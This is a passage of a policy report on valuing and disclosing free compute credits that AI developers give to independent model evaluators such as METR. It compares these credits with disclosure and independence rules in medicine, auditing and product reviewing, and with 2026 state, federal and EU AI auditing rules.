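Even an evaluator that wanted to report its credits would have to choose a value. The $400,000 figure for the OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation comes from the investigators as well as the press. Wijk and colleagues state that they took no payment, and add in a footnote that they accepted free API credits under METR's standard policy and used roughly $400,000 worth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took part under contract to METR, so METR is more likely than Redwood to have had something to record.

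The footnote does not explain the basis of the estimate. One reader, commenting online on the report by Wijk and colleagues, assumed it was based on the prices API customers pay, which is the most natural reading. The estimate works out to about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators reviewed. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, and the investigators' AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

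List price is easy to check, but it may be more than anyone would have paid. Large customers negotiate discounts, and subscriptions can be far cheaper than paying by the token. The blog post *The end of free tokens* (2026) describes one user's month of Claude usage, which was worth $5,098.85 at list price but was covered by a $200 subscription. The post divides the list-price figure by four to allow for error, and the result is still more than six times the subscription price. An ordinary subscription would not have supported the investigation, but the example shows how far list price can be from what a user spends.

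The developer's marginal cost is lower than the list price if it makes a profit on each token. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the price is profit over the cost of running the model:

$400,000 × (1 − 0.60) = $160,000

At an 80% margin, providing the credits would cost the developer $80,000. If the machines would otherwise be idle, the cost might be little more than the electricity. But if the developer is short of computing power and turns away customers to serve the evaluator, it also loses their business, and the real cost moves back towards the list price.

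Replacement cost is what the evaluator would have spent if the developer had given it nothing. Suppose METR could have negotiated a 10% discount and would have used a quarter fewer tokens if it had been paying:

$400,000 × 0.90 × 0.75 = $270,000

Both percentages are invented, but the second reflects people's real tendency to use more of something when it is free, including for purposes they would not pay for. Switching to a cheaper model could reduce the replacement cost further. Readers of the report asked whether the investigators could have used Anthropic's models or ones that anyone can download, and the report did not make this clear.

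| Measure | Value | Share of METR's 2024 contributions | Share of the $71 million committed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $400,000 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Developer's marginal cost, at a hypothetical 60% margin | $160,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Evaluator's replacement cost, under the assumptions above | $270,000 | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Each measure is useful for something different. Accounting rules call for fair value, which is based on market prices and so is usually closest to the list price, less any discount comparable customers get. Marginal cost indicates what the developer gave up. Replacement cost is the best guide to financial dependence, because it estimates how much money the evaluator would need if the credits stopped.

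None of the three covers everything OpenAI supplied. The company raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, $400,000 buys 80 billion tokens, which would take about 33 hours to process at the first limit and a little over three at the last. OpenAI also let the investigators use its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the filters that block hacking-related requests, which they describe as crucial. METR could not simply have bought that version, so this part of the support had no ordinary replacement cost. Because the investigators could not have done the work in the time available without AI, the credits may have been worth more to them than the list price.

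Organisations may also choose the measure that gives them a convenient number. ASU 2020-07 followed concerns that charities were overvaluing donated medicines to appear larger and more efficient. Wipfli's *Answering FAQs around ASU 2020-07 and contributed nonfinancial assets* recounts that some had used American wholesale prices for drugs that the donors had forbidden them to sell in the United States. Credits similarly have a public price but usually no legal resale market. Unlike those charities, an evaluator may prefer a low figure, because it makes the evaluator look more independent. A developer that wants to appear generous has reason to prefer the list price.

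The investigation's credits were small next to METR's income on any of these measures. METR's 2024 surplus alone was more than 13 times their list price. The credits look larger next to the funding a single line of work could use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that each of the organisation's three main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, and $400,000 is 8% of that.

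The comparisons have limits. The credits date from 2026 and the tax return from 2024. The $71 million is in commitments, which METR would record as income at once if they are unconditional but only later if they depend on something METR has yet to do. The $400,000 covers one investigation, not a year's use.

### What the stolen credits show

In March 2026, thieves used about $600,000 worth of METR's free credits, the larger of the two public figures for those credits. If METR had valued its gifts in kind from the developer's usage records, the stolen credits would have been counted as extra support.

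The three measures of the stolen usage differ widely. Its list price was about $600,000, and the developer's marginal cost would have been $240,000 at the same hypothetical 60% margin. METR's replacement cost was zero, because it would not have paid for a thief's usage. METR did bear other costs, since its staff and an outside security firm had to investigate.

An evaluator that reports its free credits should report what it used for its own work and list any theft or waste separately, which is harder than copying a number from a dashboard. Failed runs and abandoned experiments count as its own work, because they are a normal part of research and an evaluator that paid for its tokens would have paid for those too.

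The theft also shows that monitoring can weaken when the evaluator doesn't pay for its usage. Over three weeks, the thieves used an average of about $28,600 a day, more than METR's average total spending in 2024 of about $22,500 a day, including salaries. An organisation that paid for its tokens would probably have noticed a new expense of that size. Besides the missing spending ceiling, METR says it was harder to notice the theft because testing unreleased models produces many spurious errors and because its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit a rate limit.

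Paying customers can suffer the same kind of theft. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), a small software company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI, but Google billed it $82,314.44 for roughly two days' use after someone misused its API key. Google had not agreed to reduce the bill when the article appeared in March. Being billed gave the company an exact record of the cost and a strong reason to care about it.

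METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and set up monitoring for unusual use. The same tools could help an evaluator measure its in-kind support by letting it total the tokens it uses for each developer's assessments and for its other research.

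## How do medicine, auditing and product reviewing treat support in kind?

Doctors, financial auditors and product reviewers all judge companies that could give them free goods. The rules in these fields mostly don't depend on whether such goods count as compensation. Drug companies must report free equipment whatever they call it, auditors must refuse nearly all gifts from clients, and Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, buys what it tests. The rules differ more on materials a tester needs to do the test.

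### What drug and device companies must report

Under the US Open Payments programme, makers of drugs and medical devices report what they give to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, publishes the reports. The programme's regulations, *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests* (eCFR, 2013), cover transfers of "anything of value".

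A company classifies each transfer by its form, such as cash or "in-kind items or services", and separately by its nature. The 18 categories of nature include consulting fees, compensation for other services, gifts, grants and research. A free machine is an in-kind item by form and could be a gift or a grant by nature. If the company argued that the machine was not compensation, the category might change, but the company would still have to report it.

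In 2026, companies don't have to report an item worth less than $13.82 unless what they give the same recipient totals more than $138.13 for the year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation, which is about 2,900 times the yearly threshold.

Companies don't have to report samples that are meant for patients and not for sale, or educational materials that patients use, since the doctor only passes these on. They can also leave out discounts and rebates. Under the same rule, AI developers could avoid disclosing free credits by charging a nominal price for them and calling the rest a discount.

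The exemption closest to an evaluator's situation is for short loans. A company that lends a doctor a device to evaluate must report the loan only if it lasts more than 90 days in a calendar year. For medical supplies, which get used up, the limit is a quantity equal to 90 days of average use.

Research materials have no general exemption from reporting. When a company supports a study under a written agreement or a research protocol, it reports the total amount, including all research-related costs that those documents cover. It also names the study, the institution and the doctor in charge, if there is one. CMS lists these entries separately from general payments so that a hospital's trial budget is not mistaken for a doctor's speaking fees. According to CMS's *Data Overview*, research accounted for $9.50 billion of the $14.67 billion that companies reported for 2025.

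Companies can ask for a delay in publication when the research concerns a new product. They still report to CMS on the normal schedule, but CMS doesn't publish the entry until regulators approve the product or four years have passed, whichever comes first. The delay protects commercial secrets without hiding the support from the government. An AI developer might reasonably want the same protection for an unreleased model, though four years is a long time in AI development.

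Open Payments requires the company that gives the support to report it. Recipients get at least 45 days to check the entries about them, and if they and the company cannot agree, CMS publishes the company's version and marks it as disputed. Before yearly adjustments, the penalty is $1,000 to $10,000 for each item a company fails to report properly, and up to $100,000 if the failure is knowing. A company must also report support that it directs an intermediary to pass on, unless it does not know who the recipient is. If the same exception applied to a common fund for evaluators, a donor that could not tell who received its money would have nothing to report.

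The comparison with AI credits fails in at least two ways. Open Payments deals mainly with people who choose a company's products for others, such as a doctor whose preference for one firm's drug directly brings it sales. An AI evaluator supplies a judgement that others may rely on, much as an independent drug-testing laboratory does, and such a laboratory would not be a covered recipient. The loan exemption is also based on the assumption that the doctor has little left after returning the device, but an evaluator that spends credits on engineering keeps the software.

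### What medical authors must disclose

Medical researchers also have to disclose support themselves. Many journals ask authors to complete a disclosure form published by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An earlier version of the form, ICMJE (2020), listed drugs and equipment from a company under "non-financial support", along with travel and help with writing. It used "personal fees" only for money that an author received for services.

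Calling a free machine "non-financial" support is unhelpful when the laboratory would otherwise have had to pay for it. In a draft revision, ICMJE asked authors directly about "equipment, materials, drugs, writing, or other services". The form in use by March 2023, ICMJE (2023), has a similar item that also covers gifts, so authors no longer have to decide whether free equipment is financial before disclosing it.

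On the current form, authors also disclose all support for the work being published, including study materials, no matter how long ago they received it. For most other relationships, they disclose only those from the past 36 months. Neither part makes an exception for essential materials. If only the manufacturer can supply an experimental drug, authors still disclose that it did, and readers can decide how much that matters.

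On the form, authors name the giver but do not have to state the value of the support. An author who received a few hundred dollars' worth of chemicals could give almost the same answer as one who received a very expensive scanner. The form therefore works well for showing that a relationship exists but poorly for judging financial dependence, because that requires knowing the amount.

An experimental drug is a good match for an unreleased AI model because only the maker can supply it for testing. The comparison works poorly for general credits, since a trial's protocol sets how much of the drug the investigators need and they have little use for any left over. A drug also cannot be used to analyse the results of its own trial, whereas OpenAI's model was used for much of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation. Disclosing that a company supplied "study materials" would not tell readers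 that the model was also used for analysis.

### Gifts and business relationships in auditing

A company pays the auditor that checks its financial statements, so auditing rules cannot ban payment. Instead, they restrict how the client pays, what else it may give the auditor, and how much of the auditor's income may come from that client.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets these limits for listed companies in Rule 2-01, part of *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* (1972). Under the general standard, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor checking its own work, or makes the auditor a manager or advocate for the client.

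Rule 2-01 also bans certain arrangements outright, including contingent fees, which a client pays only if the auditor reaches a specified result, or which vary with the result. A fee may still vary with the complexity of the work. The ban covers any service or product that the auditor sells to the client, so a firm cannot charge a flat fee for the audit and a success bonus for something else. OpenAI and Apollo Research voluntarily follow a similar rule.

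Auditors also must not have a direct or material indirect business relationship with a client, except as "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". A firm that audits a software company can use that company's spreadsheet software if it buys it as other customers do. This exception is probably the closest parallel in auditing to an evaluator's use of a developer's public models. But it covers paying customers, and a large free supply that ordinary customers cannot get would be hard to fit under it.

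The SEC's Rule 2-01 on auditor independence has no separate limit for gifts of goods. In *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017, last updated in 2019), the SEC's staff explain that they judge gifts and entertainment under the general standard. They consider all the circumstances, and note that the kind and frequency of gifts may reveal a close personal relationship. Under the rule, an auditor who unexpectedly receives a client's shares as a gift can remain independent by disposing of them within 30 days, but an evaluator cannot return tokens that have already been used.

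In another answer, the staff say that an auditor may appear to have an interest in how well a client does if the client owes it large overdue fees. An auditor's independence can thus suffer when a client withholds money that the auditor has already earned.

Most other countries' rules draw on the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which treats gifts from audit clients separately from gifts in general. ACCA, an accounting body based in London, reproduces the code in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). Under the code, accountants must identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are by asking what a reasonable and informed third party would think, and reduce them to an acceptable level. One part of the code covers assurance work other than audits. Such work is closer to testing an AI model than auditing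 accounts is.

The IESBA Code requires firms and audit team members to refuse gifts from an audit client unless their value is "trivial and inconsequential". The *Code of Professional Conduct for Registered Auditors*, from South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors, explains that no safeguard could adequately reduce the threat from a larger gift. Disclosing such a gift therefore does not make it acceptable.

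The code sets no monetary threshold for "trivial". *Gifts and hospitality*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), confirms this and says that firms may set different limits for different clients. It is hard to imagine a firm setting a limit of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The IESBA Code also bans contingent fees for audits and restricts close business relationships with clients. As in the United States, an auditor can normally buy a client's goods in the ordinary course of business and at arm's length, meaning on terms that unconnected parties would agree to.

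### Fee dependence and access to the books

An auditor can follow every rule on gifts and still depend on one client for its income. Rule 2-01 doesn't cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client, so the SEC would consider heavy dependence under its general standard for independence. American listed companies must publish what they pay their auditors, divided into audit and other fees, in the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings.

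The IESBA Code does use percentages. For a listed company or another client of public interest, the limit is 15% of the audit firm's total fees. If the client exceeds it for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's work before it issues its opinion. After five years, the firm must normally resign. Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year and one listed client pays $3.4 million of it:

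$3.4 million ÷ $20 million = 17%

The firm could keep this client for a limited time if it had an outside review. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and the remedy is a review.

This calculation counts only fees, so it would miss free credits. An evaluator that charged nothing and ran all its tests on one developer's free credits would have a fee dependence of zero. A similar limit for evaluators would have to include the value of support in kind in both the numerator and the denominator, and the result would depend on whether the credits were valued at list price, marginal cost or replacement cost.

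Clients also give auditors access to their books, which no one counts as a fee. Auditors see contracts, bank records and internal systems, and take up much of the client's staff time. None of this is for sale, and the duty of confidentiality prevents auditors from using what they learn for their own benefit. The access is useful only for doing the audit, so it does not make the auditor richer.

The auditor also does not have to be grateful for access to a company's books. A listed company needs an audit opinion, and an auditor that cannot see enough evidence can qualify its opinion or decline to give one, which would alarm investors. Withholding the books therefore harms the company at least as much as the auditor.

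An evaluator's special access, like an auditor's access to a client's books, is useful for little except the assessment. The comparison with auditing therefore supports treating access as something other than pay. But it does not show that an evaluator would feel free to displease the developer that grants the access, because a developer that chooses its own evaluators can invite a different one next time. Such access is also rare enough to raise an evaluator's standing, whereas every audit firm sees its clients' accounts.

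The American rules may soon change. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported that the SEC was preparing new guidance on auditors' conflicts of interest. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, also suggested that the board overseeing US auditors could revise or drop ethics rules it had adopted as a temporary measure more than twenty years earlier. In June, he denied that the SEC was trying to weaken its independence standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026).

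### Free products and early access for reviewers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers free products in its Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies the law against deceptive advertising to people who recommend products. An endorser must disclose a connection with the seller, such as receiving a free product, if people would not expect the connection and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement.

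Free and discounted products count as such a connection, even if the seller asked for nothing in return and even if they have nothing to do with the product being endorsed. Since 2023 the Guides have also named early access as a possible benefit to the endorser. A reviewer who can publish before everyone else may gain a large audience. The medical and auditing rules have no equivalent, perhaps because an auditor gains little prestige from being first to see a company's accounts.

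The FTC makes no exception for a product that the reviewer needs to write the review. Its staff recommend disclosing the free use of a car for a month, even if the reviewer returns it. Under Open Payments, by contrast, a company could lend a doctor a device for a month without reporting it. The FTC is concerned with someone who influences an audience, while the Open Payments exemption lets a potential user try the product.

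Reviewers may not need to disclose support that their audience already assumes they receive. Readers of a newspaper's book reviews probably assume the critic did not pay for the book. They would be less likely to guess that a customer praising a blender online got it free. People who follow AI closely may assume that evaluators receive free tokens, but most of the public has no reason to know.

The disclosure must be hard to miss, but it need not state an amount. A reviewer can say that the company provided the product. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from offering compensation or other incentives for consumer reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Like the ban on contingent fees in auditing, it applies even if the reviewer would have given the same opinion without the incentive.

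The Guides apply to endorsements in marketing. An independent report on the dangers of an AI model is not an endorsement merely because the developer supplied the tokens, though this could change if the developer used favourable passages to advertise the model. The comparison also fails because disclosure does less to protect people from a biased AI evaluation than from a biased product review. Someone who distrusts a sponsored blender review can easily find another review or buy a different blender. There may be only one outside report on an unreleased model, and people who never use the model may still bear the risks.

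### Buying the product instead

Consumer Reports avoids the problem by buying the products it rates. Its shoppers go to ordinary retailers and don't reveal who they work for. It does not accept free samples for its ratings or run advertisements for outside companies. Buying anonymously also prevents a manufacturer from choosing which item is tested, for example by sending its best washing machine.

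Consumer Reports has sometimes rented new car models from their manufacturers before it could buy them, to give readers a first impression. It later buys its own car for its ratings. Because it pays a rental fee, little of this early access is a gift, but the manufacturer still knows who has the car. That is presumably why Consumer Reports does not base its ratings on the rented car.

An AI evaluator could copy the first part of this policy for public models, as Iterate.ai did in its small comparison. But an evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model anonymously, because the developer must grant access and knows which version it is providing. Waiting until the model is on sale would defeat the purpose of a test meant to inform the release decision.

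Even a public model is harder to test anonymously than a washing machine. Once a reviewer has bought the machine, the manufacturer cannot see what happens to it or change it. A developer usually runs the model on its own servers, where it can record the evaluator's requests and could in principle alter the model between tests. If the evaluator paid for the tokens, it would no longer be receiving a gift, but the developer could still do both. The exception is a model that anyone can download, which an evaluator can run on its own hardware or on hardware rented from another company.

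### The exception for test materials

The six sets of rules and practices differ most in how they treat materials that are necessary for the test.

| System | Does support in kind count? | Is there an exception for materials needed for the test? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Payments | Yes, above a low threshold | Yes for short loans and limited supplies; no general one for research | Disclosure by the company, with amounts |
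| ICMJE form | Yes | No | Disclosure by the author, without amounts |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | Yes, under the general standard | Access to records is not a fee; the auditor may buy the client's goods as an ordinary customer | Ban on contingent fees and most business relationships; gifts judged case by case |
| IESBA Code | Yes, unless trivial and inconsequential | Same position as the SEC on records and ordinary purchases | Ban on larger gifts and contingent fees; limits on fee dependence |
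| FTC Endorsement Guides | Yes, including early access | No, but no disclosure is needed if the audience expects the connection | Disclosure in the endorsement, without amounts |
| Consumer Reports | Yes | No for ratings; it has paid to rent cars for first impressions | Self-imposed ban on free samples |

Only Open Payments has a written exemption for trying out a product, and it limits the time or quantity. The limit matters because recipients can easily exaggerate how much of a product they need, or for how long. A clinic that borrows a scanner to evaluate it, for example, can also use it to treat patients for a year. Under the rule, a loan must be reported once it exceeds 90 days, and no one has to prove how the clinic used the scanner.

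That limit would be hard to apply to AI. For supplies that get used up, Open Payments bases it on average daily use, and doctors use bandages or test strips at a fairly steady rate. Evaluators use tokens less evenly. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, used a great many in a few days. An allowance based on an ordinary week would have been far too small for that work, while one large enough for it would leave plenty of tokens for other purposes in an ordinary week. A workable exemption would probably have to be based on the plan for each assessment, the equivalent of a drug trial's protocol, and count anything beyond the plan as general support.

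## What do AI laws and evaluation standards require?

The AI laws that American states passed in 2026 limit what an auditor may accept from the company it audits. Their rules on independence use words such as "payment", "compensation" and "financial interest", but do not mention compute credits. The main duties don't begin until 2028 or 2029, so no regulator or court has had to decide whether those words cover free credits.

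Suppose a developer gives an evaluator $400,000 in free credits, roughly the amount in the OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation, and the evaluator charges nothing for its assessment. The enacted laws would probably all allow the evaluator to keep the credits, and none clearly requires it to publish the amount.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Start of the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | State agency must set its criteria by 1 January 2028; audits stay voluntary |
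| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | In force from 1 January 2027; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | None |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to binding law | Already applies to companies that signed |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Applies to evaluators that adopt it |
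| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Research proposal | None |
| September 2026 pledges and White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Companies began signing agreements with evaluators in autumn 2026 |

### Payment and dependence in California's SB 813

SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. California's Government Operations Agency will designate the IVOs. Developers don't have to hire one, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, so an audit could help the developer in court.

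The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists points the agency must consider when writing its criteria. Under these points, an IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates" if the payment does not depend on the results. It must also manage its conflicts of interest so that "financial relationships" do not affect its judgement, and have "no operational or management dependence" on the developer.

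If the $400,000 in credits is payment, the agency would have to judge whether it is a reasonable market rate, which is harder to do for tokens than for a consulting fee. If the credits cover only the testing, the evaluator gains nothing extra, whatever their list price. If half the credits are left over for other research, the evaluator has in effect received a $200,000 fee.

If the credits are not payment, they probably still fall under the broader term "financial relationship." The agency could then accept them, limit them or require safeguards.

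The phrase "operational dependence" may cover credits better than any of the financial terms. An evaluator that runs its software and analysis on one developer's free models would have to stop or slow down if the developer cut it off. But a literal reading would also exclude everyone who tests unreleased models, because only the developer can supply them. The agency will presumably have to read the phrase more narrowly, perhaps by asking whether the evaluator could keep operating without the developer's help, rather than whether it could finish a particular test. Credits would then count against an evaluator in proportion to how much it relied on them, and access to the model under assessment would not count.

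An earlier draft was stricter. A late-August version shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The next version dropped "financial" and added the permission to accept payment. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates the last two rounds of amendments to 24 and 26 August, and both chambers approved the bill on 30 August.

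The two changes make sense together. An auditor that relies on fees from developers depends on them financially, so a flat ban on financial dependence would have been hard to combine with paid audits. But dropping that ban also removed the clearest legal ground for objecting to an evaluator that gets much of its computing from one company.

The law requires applicants to supply enough information to address the agency's criteria, so the agency could ask each of them to list in-kind support, such as compute credits, and its value. An applicant that received credits but claimed to receive nothing from developers would risk losing its designation, because the agency must consider material misrepresentations when it sets rules for suspending IVOs.

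The yearly report that each IVO must send to the agency and the Legislature is less useful for this purpose because it covers *changes* to sources of funding that are relevant to conflicts of interest or independence. An evaluator that had received $400,000 in credits every year since before its designation would have no change to report.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, opposed the bill. *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), its letter to the bill's author, argued that the criteria on expertise and conflicts of interest left substantial questions unanswered, and that California should rely on established accreditation processes. The letter is dated 25 August, a day before the final amendments added the rules on payment. They partly answered the objection, but the agency still has to decide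 what counts as payment.

### Compensation in California's AB 1405

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

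Much of evaluators' work falls outside that definition. AB 1405 does not restrict the credits a nonprofit uses to measure how well a model can hack for its own research, because the nonprofit is not checking anyone's legal compliance. The definition would probably cover an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires of large AI companies.

A registered auditor must turn down a covered audit if a reasonable observer would expect a financial or other interest or relationship to impair the auditor's independence. Under the law, however, "reasonable compensation" for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest.

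This exception gives an evaluator a reason to call its credits compensation. The $400,000 does not disqualify the evaluator if it is reasonable pay for the audit. Otherwise, the exception does not apply, and the agency has to judge whether the relationship is likely to impair the evaluator's independence. OpenAI's broader use of "compensation", which includes credits, would therefore protect METR more under this law than METR's own statement that it takes none.

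The exception covers only pay for performing the audit. If the evaluator used $150,000 of the credits on the audit and the other $250,000 on unrelated research, only the $150,000 could be compensation for the audit. The agency would have to assess the rest as an ordinary financial relationship, and it might well object to a benefit larger than the cost of the work.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must describe the limits of the audit, including any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". An auditor that ran out of tokens before it finished would have to report what it had not assessed, but not who paid for the tokens it used. For the public registry, auditors must submit information about their services, certifications and methods, but not their funding.

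Licensed accountants instead meet the independence requirements by complying with their profession's own standards, which also restrict gifts from clients. An accounting firm and an AI safety nonprofit that accept the same free credits for the same kind of audit could therefore be judged under different independence rules.

AB 1405 is more specific about jobs than about credits. People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept employment with the company during the audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. These rules cover most of the gap that Bak-Coleman criticised in AEF-1's rules on staff.

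### Financial interests in Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor. The earlier laws in California and New York require safety reporting but no annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

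The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a state senator filed in May, bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor for its services, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results.

The amendment does not define "financial interest", but the phrase usually refers to something like shares or a loan, whose value depends on how the company does. Once the evaluator has used its free credits, it holds nothing. An unused prepaid balance is a claim on the developer, but it would not gain value if the developer's share price rose. The evaluator with $400,000 in credits could therefore probably carry out the Illinois audit. Classifying the credits as payment would not change this, because the clause allows payment.

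Credits are most likely to fall outside the wording of the disclosure requirements. The auditor's report must describe its procedures for managing conflicts and list the conflicts of "any personnel involved in the audit". The developer must then publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. But free credits normally go to the organisation rather than to individual auditors, so an evaluator could accurately list no personal conflicts even if it relied entirely on the developer's credits for compute. A careful evaluator would mention the credits when describing its procedures.

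The clause requires the developer to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This puts the auditor in much the same position as a financial auditor, though the developer can still choose a different auditor each year.

Developers may require auditors to review sensitive material on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. If the records run to millions of pages, the auditor may need AI to search them, and those restrictions might force it to use the developer's own computers. The developer would then be supplying computing as part of its legal duty to cooperate. Treating that as a gift would be odd, but the arrangement would raise the same concern as the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's model read the evidence about OpenAI's agents.

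The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also defines "deploy" to exclude giving a third party a model mainly for research, development or evaluation. A developer can therefore give evaluators an unreleased model without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

Other states have gone less far. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists a Connecticut pilot programme for up to five IVOs and a Virginia law that lets a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would license organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry. If it passes, officials will have to decide whether an evaluator that uses large amounts of free tokens counts as independent.

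### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that legislators released in June, would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. In September, MLex (2026) reported that federal AI legislation was still stalled, even though California's governor and major AI companies were calling for it.

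The evaluator in the example would need a licence under the FRONTIER AI Act before it could do the required assessments. The conditions of that licence would matter more to it than the general requirement to be independent. If it assessed a developer twice a year and each assessment used $400,000 in tokens, the developer would supply $800,000 in credits a year, or the evaluator would have to find that money elsewhere.

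Anthropic has proposed its own definition of independence for federal law. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the California bill, quotes the company's policy framework. The framework would require that an evaluator not have "a financial interest in the developer" and that the individuals who conduct the review be free of major conflicts of interest.

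The framework has the same gap as the Illinois clause. It covers an evaluator's stake in the company and the personal conflicts of the evaluator's staff, but little of what the company gives the evaluator as an organisation. An evaluator with $400,000 in Anthropic credits would probably comply with it. The framework is stronger on publication, because evaluators could generally publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

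### The European code

The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's binding AI Act. The Code normally expects independent outside evaluators to test models that could pose risks on a very large scale. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early and still cannot find anyone qualified.

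The Code's concept of independence is close to the one in California's August draft and includes not depending financially on the developer. Under that test, how much $400,000 in credits matters would depend on the evaluator's size. But the Code also calls on developers to give outside evaluators adequate resources, and to give some of them free access to models after release to look for new risks.

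These provisions are compatible only if free use of the model under test does not, by itself, make an evaluator financially dependent. This reading is sensible, and it supports treating credits for a required test differently from credits for general use. An evaluator could say that the developer provided the test credits to comply with the Code, but not that this was why it provided tokens the evaluator used to write software for another project.

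### Voluntary standards and proposals

AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Unlike under the American laws, the evaluator in the example would therefore have to consider whether the credits made it dependent on the developer, though it would not have to refuse them.

For a small organisation with $1 million a year in cash, the credits would be a large part of its total resources:

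$400,000 ÷ ($1,000,000 + $400,000) = 29%

Most readers would call that dependence. METR spent about $8.2 million in 2024. If that figure included no free credits, the same $400,000 would have been under 5% of its total resources. METR could reasonably conclude that one such allowance did not make it financially dependent, but readers could check this only if they knew how many credits it received from each company over the year. The calculation also leaves out special access, which METR would find much harder to replace.

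*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. It would also require waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor.

The term "financial relationships" is broad enough to include free credits, and a recurring supply worth $400,000 would be difficult to leave out. A disclosure could still be one sentence naming the developer, unless the rule also required the credits' value.

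The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, such as a common fund. A fund that covered only fees would not reduce the dependence of an evaluator that charges none, so the fund would have to pay for tokens too.

Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of how assessments work but also a stake in the rules. The paper's recommendations on disclosure and waiting periods would restrict these authors' own organisations, which makes the recommendations more credible. Its call for AI companies, governments and philanthropists to spend more on auditing research deserves a little more caution, because those organisations could benefit. Not all the authors endorse every claim in the paper.

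The paper recommends giving auditors deep access to non-public information, with more access for audits meant to provide more confidence. Like the Illinois clause, it treats this access as necessary for doing the work properly. None of these texts treats access to a system as payment for assessing it.

### The commitments of September 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Key Institutional Considerations* points out that the companies still control the terms of such arrangements, and that disputes over publishing findings had already begun. The pledges did not settle who would pay the evaluators' salaries, who would supply their computing, or whether anyone would publish the value of that computing.

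Embedding also makes credits harder to count. An outside evaluator's account records its usage, such as $400,000 in tokens. An embedded evaluator may use the company's internal models on a company laptop, with no allowance and no bill. It could do the same analysis and truthfully report that it had received no credits. A rule that covered computing in any form, rather than only "credits", would include this support.

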